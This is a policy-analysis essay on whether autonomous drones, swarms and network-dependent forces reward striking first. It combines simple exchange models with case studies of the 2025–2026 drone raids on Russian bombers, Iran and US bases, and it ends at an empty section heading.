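In a simple example, two identical fleets have four ships each. Each ship fires four accurate missiles, can stop two, and is out of action after two hits. The fleet that fires first sends 16 missiles. The other stops 8, and the remaining 8 disable all four of its ships, so it can't fire back. If each ship can stop three missiles instead, four get through and disable two ships. The two survivors fire eight missiles, and the first fleet stops them all. If each ship can stop four missiles, only two more than in the first case, the first salvo disables no ships.

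Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, concluded that combat becomes unstable as the forces' combat power grows relative to their ability to survive. By "stable" he meant that the stronger side reliably wins, which is different from having no reason to fire first. The two are connected, though, because when one salvo can wipe out a fleet, the weaker side can win by shooting first, and the stronger side has to worry about that.

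A fleet must also find its targets, and Hughes allowed for this by scaling down the firepower of a side with poor scouting. Concealment is even more important on land. Armstrong's *Salvo Combat With Area Fire* describes an earlier thesis in which truck-mounted missile launchers fight ships offshore. The launchers have no active defences and can take little damage, so they depend on partial concealment.

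### An invented exchange of drones

In a simple example, two sides each have 100 launchers, with 10 drones per launcher. The attacker sends 5 drones at every launcher it has located, and each drone has a 0.3 chance of destroying its target. A targeted launcher has a 0.7 chance of surviving each drone, so its chance of surviving all five is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17.

| Launchers located | Drones sent | Launchers surviving | Defender's drones left | Attacker's drones left |
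|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 150 | about 75 | 750 | 850 |
| 60 | 300 | about 50 | 501 | 700 |
| 100 | 500 | about 17 | 168 | 500 |

Several assumptions lie behind these averages:

- The attack comes without warning, so no launcher moves or fires before the drones arrive.
- The defender has no interceptors, jammers or decoys.
- Each drone succeeds or fails independently of the others.
- A destroyed launcher loses all ten of its drones, and a surviving one can fire all ten.
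- The attacker does not check the results and attack again.

Locating the launchers matters most here. With 30 launchers located, doubling each drone's chance of success to 0.6 cuts the number of survivors only from 75 to 70, and even perfect drones could not cut it further. Locating the other 70 launchers cuts it from 75 to 17 without any improvement in the drones. Accuracy becomes important once the attacker has located all 100, because doubling the drones' chance of success then leaves about one launcher instead of 17.

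As with the submarines, it matters whether the drones fail independently. If all five drones sent at a launcher succeed or fail together because they are exposed to the same jammer or software fault, they are no more likely to destroy it than one drone, and about 70 launchers survive instead of 17.

The number of drones in each launcher also affects the incentive to strike first. In the example, the attacker uses 5 drones to destroy an average of 8.3. Suppose instead that each side spreads its 1,000 drones over 500 launchers, two to a launcher. An attacker using all its drones could target 200 launchers and would destroy about 166. The defender would have about 670 drones left and the attacker none, so striking first would put the attacker at a disadvantage even though both sides started with as many drones as before.

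Saving money often strengthens the incentive to strike first. In his memoir, which RAND published in 2008, Kent recalled using the same survival formula in the 1960s to plan the Minuteman III missile force. He wanted the cheapest force from which 600 warheads would survive an attack by 800 Soviet warheads, each with an even chance of destroying a silo. He calculated that this would take about 1,631 warheads on 552 missiles, of which only 37 per cent would survive. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research, called the analysis clever, "maybe too clever", because the answer depended on the assumed threat. On Kent's figures, the 800 Soviet warheads would also have destroyed about 1,030 American ones, so the cheapest way to keep 600 warheads safe gave the Soviet Union a favourable exchange if it attacked.

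To calculate a/b, we still have to convert the numbers of surviving drones into costs. If 150 drones are enough to wreck the attacker's ports and power stations, even the 168 left in the worst case may deter it. If it takes 600 drones to do that much damage, only the well-hidden force will deter it.

### What the models leave out

Fear can change what leaders want as well as what they believe. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) wrote short, plausible stories that ended in a nuclear first strike, compared them with research on errors of judgement, and organized the leaders' reasoning into a model. Most of the paths to a strike involved desperation and fatalism. The imagined leaders concluded that total war was inevitable, or that they could be sure of destroying the enemy only by striking first.

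The second of these conclusions amounts to a change in λ. In the earlier example with exposed forces, a leader who cares only about his own country has a λ of 0 and a ratio of 0.67. If he comes to care twice as much about destroying the enemy as about sparing his own country, the ratio drops to 0.47, even though neither side has moved a weapon. Davis argued that analysts usually emphasise the vulnerability of weapons too much compared with such behaviour. He also expected leaders under stress to reject some options because of their worst case and grasp at others because of their best case, where an analyst would use the average. But he noted that political leaders are seldom overawed by technical calculations and often seek a range of advice. He conceded that nobody can test such models against real first strikes.

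The models represent politics only through input values set in advance. They do not explain why one government puts p at 0.01 and another at 0.3, or how a border dispute changes the value of peace. They also omit options between all-out attack and doing nothing, such as a partial withdrawal, a warning shot or a telephone call.

Schelling also left out time pressure. He fixed the period under study and gave each side a single chance of a false alarm for the whole period. But a 1 per cent chance per day comes to about 26 per cent over a 30-day crisis. A government with five minutes to check a radar track also faces a harder choice than one with an hour, even if the forces on both sides are the same.

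Ellsberg accepted that his scheme was crude and called it, at most, "a machine for asking useful questions". He complained that policy-makers dismissed such frameworks as too simple while relying on cruder, unwritten ones. That defence is fair when the inputs are roughly known, but weaker when each side must guess what the other can do. In the drone example, the defender cannot tell how many of its launchers the attacker has located. If the true number is 30 but the defender fears it is 100, it expects to keep 17 launchers when it would really keep 75, and it may fire early as a result. The attacker can also be wrong, because some of the launchers it has located may be decoys, and it may discover this only after attacking.

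## Do autonomous conventional forces reward the side that strikes first?

A sudden attack gives an advantage when it disables much of the other side's force before that force can fight. In the hypothetical drone exchange, this required the attacker to have located most of the launchers. Researchers disagree about whether autonomous weapons make forces more vulnerable to such an attack. Some expect swarms to overwhelm any defence, which would favour whoever sends them first. Others reply that the same technology lets a defender scatter its forces and keep fighting after losing communications.

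### The case that they do

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer make the case in stages. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and favour a ban on such weapons.

Autonomous weapons may be harder to keep from spreading than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need special ores and centrifuges, which governments can watch for, while autonomous weapons use sensors and software from civilian industry. The price of the laser sensors in self-driving cars has fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars, and a thief can copy targeting software in full. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, doubts that the weapons will spread so easily. An open letter from technologists had predicted that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", but Leys points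 out that the Kalashnikov spread because it is simple, cheap and nearly unbreakable, whereas a weapon that could trouble an advanced military is none of these.

The two claims are mostly about different weapons. Many groups could build a drone that dives at anything that moves, but far fewer could build a swarm that finds camouflaged launchers among decoys. Proliferation increases the number of rivalries in which striking first might give an advantage, including those between states that cannot afford to protect their forces well, but it doesn't create that advantage by itself.

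The next stage is an arms race driven by speed, because a weapon that waits for a distant operator reacts more slowly than one that does not. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, but that it might have to reconsider if a competitor were more willing to. Altmann and Sauer expect each side to reason this way and to field weapons before anyone can agree on limits.

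In a crisis, swarms deployed close together would have a split second to respond to signs of an attack, and a glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame could set them off. Altmann and Sauer treat this as a danger of unintended war. They also expect autonomous weapons to encourage deliberate surprise attacks, for three reasons:

- Uncrewed vehicles keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, which lowers the political cost of attacking.
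- Small drones can be cheap enough to throw away.
- A swarm can attack from many directions at once, which makes it hard to stop.

Altmann and Sauer use the example of Perdix, a small American drone that fighter aircraft can release in flight. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103. Drones of this size can carry a few hundred grams at most, so they could wreck an antenna or kill a political leader but not demolish a hangar. Altmann and Sauer accept that none of the three features is radically new, and that a weapon's low price does not necessarily make anyone more likely to use it, but they think the combination gives a strong incentive to attack first.

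The first two reasons affect that incentive less than they seem to, because safer and cheaper forces reduce a government's losses whichever side starts the fighting. If uncrewed forces spare a government the same loss whether it strikes first or the enemy does, they affect its threshold for striking in the same way as peacetime losses do in Ellsberg's calculation. The threshold drops clearly when the forces are exposed and hardly at all when they are well protected. Sparing soldiers therefore does little to encourage a pre-emptive attack on a force that can hit back. The swarm's ability to get through, however, widens the gap between the outcomes of striking first and being struck first.

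Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with machines makes low-intensity conflicts between well-matched rivals more likely, and that these could grow into larger wars. Leys is less sure that they would escalate. In one of his five imagined crises, an American fighter and its uncrewed escorts fly through a zone that China has declared over disputed islands. A Chinese drone comes too close, and one of the escorts rams it. Nobody dies, so neither government faces a public demanding revenge, but both send more uncrewed patrols. Leys concludes that autonomy may make such crises more likely but less dangerous.

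As evidence, he compares the outcry when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. Two incidents are limited evidence, and neither was an attack on a fleet.

In another of Leys's scenarios, replacing American troops in South Korea with robotic sentries could invite an attack. The troops could not stop a full invasion by themselves, but Schelling observed that the deaths of soldiers in such garrisons oblige their government to respond. Losing robots would not create the same obligation, so North Korea might expect to destroy them without bringing the United States into the war, however well the sentries fought.

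Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a single cheap drone is no serious threat to an F-35 stealth fighter, but hundreds attacking together might overwhelm strong air defences such as those along China's coast. A weaker nuclear-armed state that saw a swarm destroying its air defences might conclude that its nuclear forces were next and use them before it lost them. Johnson adds that this could happen even if the swarm were incapable of a disarming attack, as long as the state believed the swarm could carry one out. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) worry more generally that emerging technologies might create an incentive to pre-empt if non-nuclear weapons could paralyse a country's retaliation.

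Beliefs can also restrain an attacker. Johnson lists reasons to distrust the weapons, including brittle software, corrupted training data and short battery life, and does not assume that militaries will fix these problems soon. A commander who shares those doubts has less reason to start a war that depends on a swarm. The pressure to "use them or lose them" is also much stronger for some weapons than for others. A military with a few large radars or crowded air bases could lose most of them in an hour, while one with a thousand cheap drones in scattered sheds loses little by waiting, unless the enemy has found the sheds.

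### Dependence on networks

A force can also be vulnerable to attacks on the systems that connect its weapons. *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (Schneider, 2016) calls this the "capability/vulnerability paradox". Digital networks make a military much stronger in battle, but losing them to an enemy attack would weaken the whole force.

Schneider uses the example of the radar for the SA-3, an old Soviet-designed air-defence missile. The analogue version needs a skilled operator and takes few instructions from outside. The digital version takes targets from distant sensors, tracks more of them and resists jamming better. The advertised chance of destroying a target rises from 0.5 to between 0.72 and 0.99. But an enemy can attack the upgraded radar through its network or software, and crews who have only ever used the automated display may not notice the deception or know how to work around it. In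 2007 Israeli aircraft entered Syria without any response from its air defences. Later, unconfirmed reports suggested that a cyber attack had shut the defences down, so the case shows only what analysts think is possible.

Schneider distinguished forces that use networks but can fight without them from forces that cannot. She placed Japan and South Korea in the first group. Few if any states belonged fully to the second, though the United States, Britain and increasingly China were moving towards it. As a state becomes dependent on its networks, both it and a weaker rival gain a reason to strike first. The rival may see an attack on the network as its only chance of winning. The stronger state, knowing this, may want to destroy the rival's means of attacking the network before the rival can use them.

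Suppose a networked force has a fighting strength of 100, which falls to 20 if it loses its network, and a simpler force has a strength of 40 that doesn't depend on a network. If neither side disrupts the other, the networked force is two and a half times as strong. If the simpler force strikes the network first, it becomes twice as strong as its opponent. Now suppose the networked force has kept enough independent equipment and training to fight at 60 without its network. The same attack still weakens it, but the attacker remains the weaker side and has much less reason to strike.

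This is why Schneider considers a moderately capable force with low vulnerability the most stable arrangement. In the example, a country might accept a peak strength of 80 instead of 100 to avoid falling to 20. Commanders may resist this because they see the extra strength in every exercise but would see the drop to 20 only in a war that started badly.

Schneider wrote about digital forces in general, but an AI-enabled force has at least as many shared points of failure:

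- **Satellites** provide communications and navigation to many units at once.
- **Data links** carry targets from sensors to weapons and orders from commanders. An enemy can jam radio links or cut undersea cables.
- **Data centres** combine reports from many sensors. A ship that relies on one for its targeting may float undamaged but have nothing to aim at.
- **Common software** puts the same flaw in every vehicle that runs it.

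Leys expects a well-equipped adversary to attack American command links early in any war. The effect would depend on the network's structure, the subject of Schneider's later *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026). A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but it breaks after losing only a few nodes. One with many small nodes and several routes between them keeps working through heavy losses, but it costs more and is harder to control. Schneider expects the incentive for deliberate escalation to be greatest when an attacker is confident of doing widespread and lasting damage, which is easier to do to a network with large hubs.

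Suppose an attack on a data centre has an 80 per cent chance of success. That is also the attacker's chance of blinding a force that relies on one centre. If any one of ten centres could serve the whole force, the attacker must disable all ten, and the chance falls to about 11 per cent if the attacks succeed or fail independently. It rises back to 80 per cent if all ten run the same software and a single hidden flaw gives access to them all.

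Schneider's original argument rested partly on what she described as a consensus that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. On that view, each new digital weapon creates targets faster than its owner can protect them. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a later report from the same think tank, finds that AI-powered cyber tools give neither attackers nor defenders a predetermined net advantage. The balance will vary from tool to tool, and decisions about research and deployment can shift it. Satellites and cables would remain exposed to physical attack even if software became much safer.

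The stronger state's incentive to strike first also seems to apply in fewer cases than the weaker state's. Bombing can destroy a jammer or an anti-satellite launcher whose location is known, but it cannot reliably destroy malicious code that the rival may already have planted. If the main threat to the network is digital, striking first may start the war without protecting the network.

Schneider's later article also reviews research on past cyber operations, war games and surveys, which finds that cyber attacks are not associated with more violent crises and sometimes calm them. This research mostly concerns how victims react, so it is reassuring about escalation after a cyber attack. It leaves largely untested whether a vulnerable network tempts someone to start a war, which is the danger the paradox describes.

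### Weapons that fight without a link

Autonomy can reduce the reward for attacking a network. Scharre (2019) argues in *Army of None* that an enemy gains less by cutting communications if weapons can find and attack targets without them. In the earlier example, autonomy would be one way to raise the force's strength without its network from 20 to 60.

Militaries are already developing uncrewed systems that can operate without a communications link. In Ukraine, both sides' systems increasingly fall back on onboard programming when jamming cuts their links, and continue until an operator regains control or the mission ends. Leys describes an earlier American research programme, CODE, in which a group of drones would fly to an area, find targets and attack them under a single operator or none. These systems are a response to jamming in battle, but they also make an opening attack on communications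 less decisive.

The drawback is that commanders cannot recall a weapon without a link. If a swarm followed the Cold War bombers' fail-safe rule and turned back unless it received a further order, an enemy could make it turn back by jamming the link. The enemy gains nothing by jamming a swarm that carries on when the link fails, but the swarm's own commanders then have no way to stop it.

In Leys's last scenario, the United States and China go to war in the South China Sea and destroy many of each other's communications satellites. Before losing contact, the United States sends out autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese naval vessel. Two weeks later the two governments agree to a ceasefire. A submersible that has not received the news sinks a Chinese cruiser, American officials admit that they cannot call the others off, and China leaves the talks. Leys compares the submersibles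 to the Japanese soldiers who kept fighting on Pacific islands for years after 1945. Japan's promise of peace was still credible because those soldiers could do little harm, whereas a modern attack submersible could do a great deal.

Leaders also change their minds, as Scharre shows with an episode from the Cuban missile crisis. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, later recalled that before sending a U-2 spy plane over Cuba, the president's advisers agreed to attack if it was shot down. A missile shot it down, but the advisers decided to wait because it might have been an accident. A weapon programmed with the earlier decision would have attacked if they couldn't reach it to change its orders.

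Fighting without a link thus affects both p and a/b, the threshold above which a government strikes. A defender that can fight on after losing its network makes a first strike less rewarding, which raises its rival's threshold. But if the defender's weapons cannot be recalled, the rival has more reason to fear an unintended attack, which raises p. The benefit is larger for weapons that stay in their launchers until a person sends them out, while the risk is larger for weapons that patrol near the enemy during a crisis.

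Scharre's thesis, *Autonomous weapons and stability*, weighs four ways fully autonomous weapons could help stability and five ways they could harm it. It concludes that widespread use would probably do harm, mainly because the weapons would sometimes attack when nobody meant them to. That conclusion doesn't depend on any advantage from striking first, because a force could start a war by accident even if it left an enemy little to gain from a surprise attack.

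### What swarms share with anti-ship missiles

Anti-ship missiles are the standard conventional example of a first-mover advantage. In Hughes's model, the first salvo could disable a whole fleet because each ship carried several missiles, could stop only a few and could survive very few hits. The pressure to strike first is greater still because missiles can arrive within minutes, before a ship can move far from where scouts saw it, and because replacing a ship takes years.

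The pressure on defenders to respond quickly has changed how ships operate. Leys cites the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on US Navy ships. Crews can set it to engage incoming missiles automatically, because they could lose the ship while waiting for a person to approve each shot.

Swarms clearly share the ability to saturate a defence. If a base can stop 20 drones at a time, the twenty-first gets through, and a swarm can coordinate its drones to arrive together. Whether swarms share the other features depends largely on the target. A port full of warships or an airfield with aircraft parked in rows has most of the weaknesses of a fleet, and a swarm that reached it could do similar harm if its drones carried enough explosive. Recent drone raids have targeted sites of this kind.

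Small drones usually lack the speed and reach of an anti-ship missile. Altmann and Sauer note that they have limited power on board, and suggest that larger "motherships" could carry them most of the way. But a mothership, like a warship, gives its owner a reason to launch early, because an enemy that destroys it also destroys every drone inside. A shipping container or truck loaded with drones has the same weakness once the enemy has found it. Moving short-range drones close to their targets may also warn the enemy.

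A swarm can be harder to destroy in a first strike than a fleet, because its owner can spread the drones over hundreds of sites and lose only a few with each site. In the launcher example, striking first became a losing exchange when each site held two drones instead of ten. The same drones might therefore strengthen their owner's incentive to attack an enemy's ships and weaken the enemy's incentive to attack the drones.

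Altmann and Sauer say that the escalatory mechanisms they describe would not take effect against an adversary without autonomous weapons. That is plausible for escalation caused by swarms reacting to each other within seconds, but less convincing for surprise attack, because a country with swarms could still gain by hitting an exposed fleet first. Knowing this, the fleet's commander would have a reason to destroy the swarms' motherships while they were still in port.

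Defences will improve as well. Johnson imagines swarms forming a wall in front of a target to intercept incoming missiles or act as decoys. Zachary Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, points out that most autonomous weapons so far have served tactical defence, from mines to guns that shoot down incoming missiles. He adds that the threat from aerial swarms is already driving improvements to air defence. He expects defensive machines to be cheaper, since they need not travel and can be designed for a known battlefield. A defender can also change the surroundings in ways that confuse an attacker's software. Russia's Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle, performed badly in Syria even without much interference of this kind. It had trouble seeing enemies more than 1.25 miles away and could not use its sensors or weapons while moving.

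Kallenborn examines whether autonomy helps attackers or defenders, but a surprise attack would remove some of the advantages he attributes to defenders. A machine that cannot move is cheap, but an enemy can map its position months in advance. It may therefore be among the first things destroyed in a surprise attack, even if it protects a border well against a slow advance. To help stability, a defence has to work from the start of a war, so it must be switched on, supplied and hard to locate before anyone knows that an attack is coming.

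A radio jammer can stop a drone that depends on a link to its operator. This does not work on an autonomous drone that uses no such link, though jamming may still disrupt its satellite navigation. Nets, guns, lasers, microwave weapons and small interceptor drones, which Ukraine has used against Russian attack drones, work on both kinds. Fielding more jammers may therefore push an opponent towards autonomy, as it has in Ukraine, while physical defences give the opponent the harder problem of fielding enough drones at a low enough cost. If an interceptor costs more than the drone it stops, a patient attacker can exhaust the defence over time. A surprise attack has to exhaust it at once, so the number of interceptors ready to fire matters more than their price.

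In these cases, range, cost or numbers account for much of what people attribute to autonomy. A semi-autonomous missile that can reach an airfield threatens the aircraft there whether a person or software chose the target. Autonomy itself has smaller effects, such as letting a few people launch more drones than they could steer and letting the drones keep radio silence, which makes their approach harder to detect. These effects could turn a raid by 30 drones into one by 300. The larger raid could overwhelm a base that can stop 50 drones, but it would add very little against launchers the attacker can't find.

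### Which forces invite a first strike?

Whether an autonomous force attracts or discourages a surprise attack depends mainly on how its owner arranges it.

| Condition | Raises the incentive to strike it first | Lowers the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Many drones in one ship, aircraft, depot or container | A few drones at each of many sites |
| Location | Fixed sites, or movements the enemy can follow | Mobile or concealed launchers, mixed with decoys |
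| Networks | All units need the same satellite, data centre or link | Units can fight separately, or over several different routes |

These conditions affect one another. If forces are dispersed but not hidden, an attacker needs more weapons to destroy them, which deters it only if weapons are scarce. Forces hidden in one place depend on keeping that location secret. For example, if a spy reports the address of a warehouse holding a hundred drones, one missile can destroy them all.

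Dispersal also tends to increase dependence on networks. Crews at 300 sites need orders and targets, and their radio traffic may reveal where they are. The owner can reduce the traffic by giving each site more independence or, at the extreme, by letting the drones choose their own targets. That protects the force against an attack on its communications, but it also gives 300 sites the ability to start a battle. If a commander keeps the launch decision, the force stays under control until launch but depends on a link that the enemy will try to cut.

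An opponent's beliefs about a force matter as much as the force's design. A government may know that its drones can fight without satellites, but a rival that believes destroying the satellites would paralyse them may still attack. The drones' ability to fight on depends on software, which, unlike a missile silo, can't be seen in satellite photographs. A country that wants rivals to believe its force is resilient may have to demonstrate it, for example by holding a public exercise with its own satellite links switched off. Such an exercise would also let the rival study how the drones behave when nobody is directing them.

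## What have real surprise attacks with drones shown?

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia with small drones its agents had smuggled in. Twelve days later Israel began a war with Iran, partly with drones it had hidden there. In 2026 unidentified drones flew over an American bomber base, and fear of an attack led the United States to withdraw its bombers from a base in Britain. The aircraft in these cases mostly stood in the open, as B-47s had in the 1950s, so the cases give some evidence of how much retaliatory power a cheap surprise attack can destroy.

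### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine's raid, Operation Spiderweb, used 117 first-person-view drones, which pilots steer using video from an on-board camera. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched them from commercial trucks near the bases, according to *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The drones had so little distance to cover that Russia's air defences could not react in time, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*.

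The SBU aimed at five bases, spread from the Arctic north-west to the Far East. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defence-intelligence company Janes, reported damaged or destroyed aircraft at four of them. The strike on the fifth, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded on the way there. According to Fakti.bg, Russia's defence ministry admitted damage to aircraft in only two regions and said its defences had repelled the attacks in the other three.

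Ukraine claimed to have damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. Other counts are much lower:

- US officials told Reuters that the drones had hit some 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*.
- The broadcaster RFE/RL used video and satellite images to confirm the loss of 11 bombers, one of which may only have been damaged. Ukrinform's *Operation Spiderweb* relayed its findings.
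- The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* put the number of destroyed aircraft visible from satellites at 15, and the number in drone footage at up to 23.

Some of the disagreement comes from gaps in the evidence. A satellite photograph shows a burnt-out wreck clearly but can miss a hole in a wing, and a drone's video may cut out before showing whether its explosive went off. At Belaya, a base in Siberia, radar images first pointed to at least four destroyed or damaged Tu-95MS bombers. Sharper photographs then showed the remains of three, TWZ reported.

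The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* puts the likely toll at seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane, or one aircraft for about every ten drones. Russia had about 52 Tu-95MS before the raid and lost about 13 per cent of them. This fits a later estimate of 45 remaining in *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), as reported by Kyrychevskyi in *Russia's arsenal of medium-range ballistic missiles Oreshnik is beginning to look significant*. Russia no longer builds the Tu-95, so it cannot easily replace those it lost.

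People spent about 18 months preparing the raid and chose the targets, while AI reportedly had a smaller part. The Express Tribune, citing the Kyiv Post, reported that Ukraine had trained software on hundreds of images of bombers in a museum in Poltava. The software could then recognise a bomber and a weak spot on it without live instructions from a pilot. It seems to have been a fallback for drones that lost their signal. A drone that found and struck a bomber this way would have acted much like an autonomous weapon, but it is unclear how many did, if any. The surprise came mainly from smuggling and secrecy, which would have worked as well with purely remote-controlled drones.

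The loss was a small share of Russia's nuclear arsenal. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* lists a total of 580 missiles and bombers, made up of 330 intercontinental missiles, 192 submarine-launched missiles and 58 strategic bombers. Seven bombers are about 1 per cent of that total. Even a raid that destroyed all 58 would have left Russia with 522 missiles, which carry most of its deployed warheads. Ukrainian sources claimed to have hit 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers, but bne IntelliNews misreported this as a third of its nuclear delivery systems, which would have been about 190 missiles and bombers.

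Bombers can enlarge a country's deployed arsenal quickly. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) estimates that Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days, while fully loading its submarines could take months and changing the warheads on its intercontinental missiles could take several years. Losing bombers therefore reduces Russia's ability to build up during a crisis more than it weakens an immediate reply to a surprise attack.

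Russia escalated its conventional attacks on Ukraine, which The Soufan Center (2025) described as a direct response to the raid. It did not use nuclear weapons, although its published policy allows their use after an attack on sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that such raids will not provoke a nuclear response within a local conventional war. A single raid is weak evidence for such a general rule. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders did not have to fear that a nuclear strike would follow. They might interpret the same raid very differently if the United States carried it out. CSIS also thought Russia might make nuclear threats if it believed Western governments had been involved.

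In the weeks after the raid, open-source analysts reported that Russia was moving bombers to more distant bases, including some in the Far East. Distance protects the bombers better against drones flown from Ukraine than against drones launched from a truck parked outside the fence, since one of the SBU's five targets was in the Far East.

### Israel's drones inside Iran

Israel's attack on 13 June 2025 combined hidden drones with a large air force. Israeli officials said that agents of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, had set up a drone base near Tehran and placed other weapons close to Iranian air defences. They said the drones struck missile launchers that could have fired at Israel, while the other weapons helped clear a path for some 200 aircraft. Israel also killed several of Iran's most senior commanders in the opening hours, which required knowing where they were.

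The aircraft delivered most of the explosives, and they returned day after day. The drones probably contributed most in the first hours, when Iran's defences and launchers were most dangerous. The drones' own effect is hard to measure because most of the details come from Israeli officials, who had reason to advertise Mossad's success.

Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the retaliatory force at risk was its ballistic missiles. Israel claimed to have disabled about half of the launchers during the war. Iran still fired a large salvo on the first evening and roughly 550 missiles over twelve days. Surprise reduced the retaliation and delayed it by some hours, but did not prevent it. Iranian authorities then arrested hundreds of people on suspicion of spying and searched for hidden drone workshops. Shelters and interceptors would have solved only part of the problem, because the attack had begun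 from inside the country.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. Their strikes killed more than 1,000 people, including the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Geo News' *Mystery drone targets American Air Force base, home to B-52 bombers*. *Pentagon Fears Drone Attacks on U.S. and Foreign Bases* (Turse, 2026) reported that Iranian missiles and drones destroyed US Navy facilities in Bahrain on 28 February. Early in the war, Iranian missiles also disabled the American air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar. These were open attacks in a war already under way, so they are better evidence about retaliation than about surprise. This was the second time Iran had absorbed a heavy opening attack and hit back. Its targets in the Gulf also included the kind of fixed hub that a networked force depends on.

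### Alarms at bomber bases in 2026

On 9 March 2026, Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, which houses nuclear-capable B-52 bombers, raised its alert level after detecting a drone. *Les États-Unis ont combattu des incursions de drones sur des bases clés* (45eNord.ca, 2026) relays a confidential briefing document, obtained by ABC News, that described several waves of 12 to 15 drones between 9 and 15 March. The drones crossed sensitive areas, including the flight line where the bombers stand. They resisted jamming, and their signals did not look like those of commercial drones. Their lights suggested that the operators might have been testing the base's reactions. A base spokesman confirmed the incursions but gave few details, and nobody has publicly established who flew the drones.

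No drone attacked anything at Barksdale. According to the briefing, though, such flights force the base to close the flight line and endanger aircraft already in the air. In a nuclear crisis, bombers escape incoming missiles by taking off before they arrive, so drones that kept a runway closed for 20 minutes could leave the bombers exposed without damaging any of them. This is an inference from the closures, since no missile attack was under way.

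There is weaker evidence for a drone plot at RAF Fairford, a British base from which American bombers had struck Iran. On 27 September police arrested five men after a report of suspicious vans heading towards the base. A week later the United States flew all 12 B-1B bombers out of the base because it feared an attack, according to Schifrin's *Suspected Iranian drone plot pushed U.S. to evacuate bombers* (2026). STL.News' *Iran Drone Threat Prompts U.S. B-1 Bomber Withdrawal* (2026) attributes the claim that Iran had planned a complex drone strike to two unnamed US officials who spoke to Reuters. Some officials thought the plan was loosely modelled on Spiderweb, according to *Βρετανία*, a Greek news report from enikos.gr.

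Iran denied involvement, and police found petrol but no explosive devices in the vans. In November American prosecutors charged three men whom they called Iranian operatives. *US charges three ‘Iranian operatives’ over UK airbase plot*, in The Straits Times, describes the charges as involving vans, barrels of fuel and metal for shrapnel, and does not mention drones. An attack on Fairford would not have threatened America's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, because the B-1B no longer carries them.

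On 9 November another 12 or 13 aircraft, mostly refuelling tankers, left RAF Mildenhall in eastern England. A US official told the Associated Press that a threat had prompted the move (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Air Force evacuates aircraft from a base in England*, 2026). Press reports linked the threat to Iran, but officials had not confirmed the link or said that an attack was imminent (IBTimes UK, *US Pulls 12 Military Aircraft From UK Base*). The same month, guards responded to unauthorised drone flights over nearby RAF Lakenheath (Stassis, *US forces respond to unauthorized drone activity at RAF Lakenheath*, 2026).

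Military analyst Jennifer Kavanagh, quoted in *US rushes 24 military aircraft from UK bases* (Cole, 2026), concluded that American bases across Europe and Asia are not secure even in peacetime and would not survive a war. The damage in Bahrain and Qatar supports her conclusion for bases close to an enemy. The evacuations from British bases are more ambiguous evidence because every aircraft got away. The Fairford evacuation still gave an opponent part of what a successful attack would have achieved, since it moved the bombers further from the war at almost no cost to the opponent. The Mildenhall tankers only moved to other bases in Europe, and half of them went to Germany, which is closer to Iran. European Command replied that its bombers could still strike from the United States. They can, but the flights are longer and require more refuelling, and the only permanent American tanker wing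 in Europe is based at Mildenhall.

Moving aircraft has been the quickest response, and President Trump defended it as cheap. Bringing bombers home helped in the 1950s because Soviet aircraft would have had to cross a radar network to reach them. Drones launched from a nearby road do not have to cross one, so Barksdale's location in Louisiana gave it little protection. At Fairford, a farmer who noticed the vans gave the first warning.

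Physical protection has been slower to arrive. The US Air Force still left its most valuable aircraft uncovered on the flight line 16 months after Spiderweb (Trevithick, 2026, *Glaring Lack Of Investment In Aircraft Shelters Highlighted By B-1B's Sudden Retreat*). On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced FORTRESS, a programme to let most American bases run for 90 days without outside supplies. Hardening the bases is part of one of the programme's five pillars (Cook, 2026, *What is FORTRESS?*), but the programme's cost and timetable are unclear, and some parts could take years. Turse reported that Hegseth also said the Pentagon was hardening every base on American soil against sabotage and drones, and that in October the Pentagon began asking for ideas about protective materials.

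CSIS argued that training, organisation and the legal authority to act matter as much as equipment. Staff at a base with good jammers and interceptors must still know who may use them over a public road, or against a drone that might belong to a hobbyist. During the opening hours of the American campaign against Iran, Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, had to use a portable counter-drone kit at another site. The kit exists because some bases cannot deal with small drones on their own.

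### From a raid to a nuclear first strike

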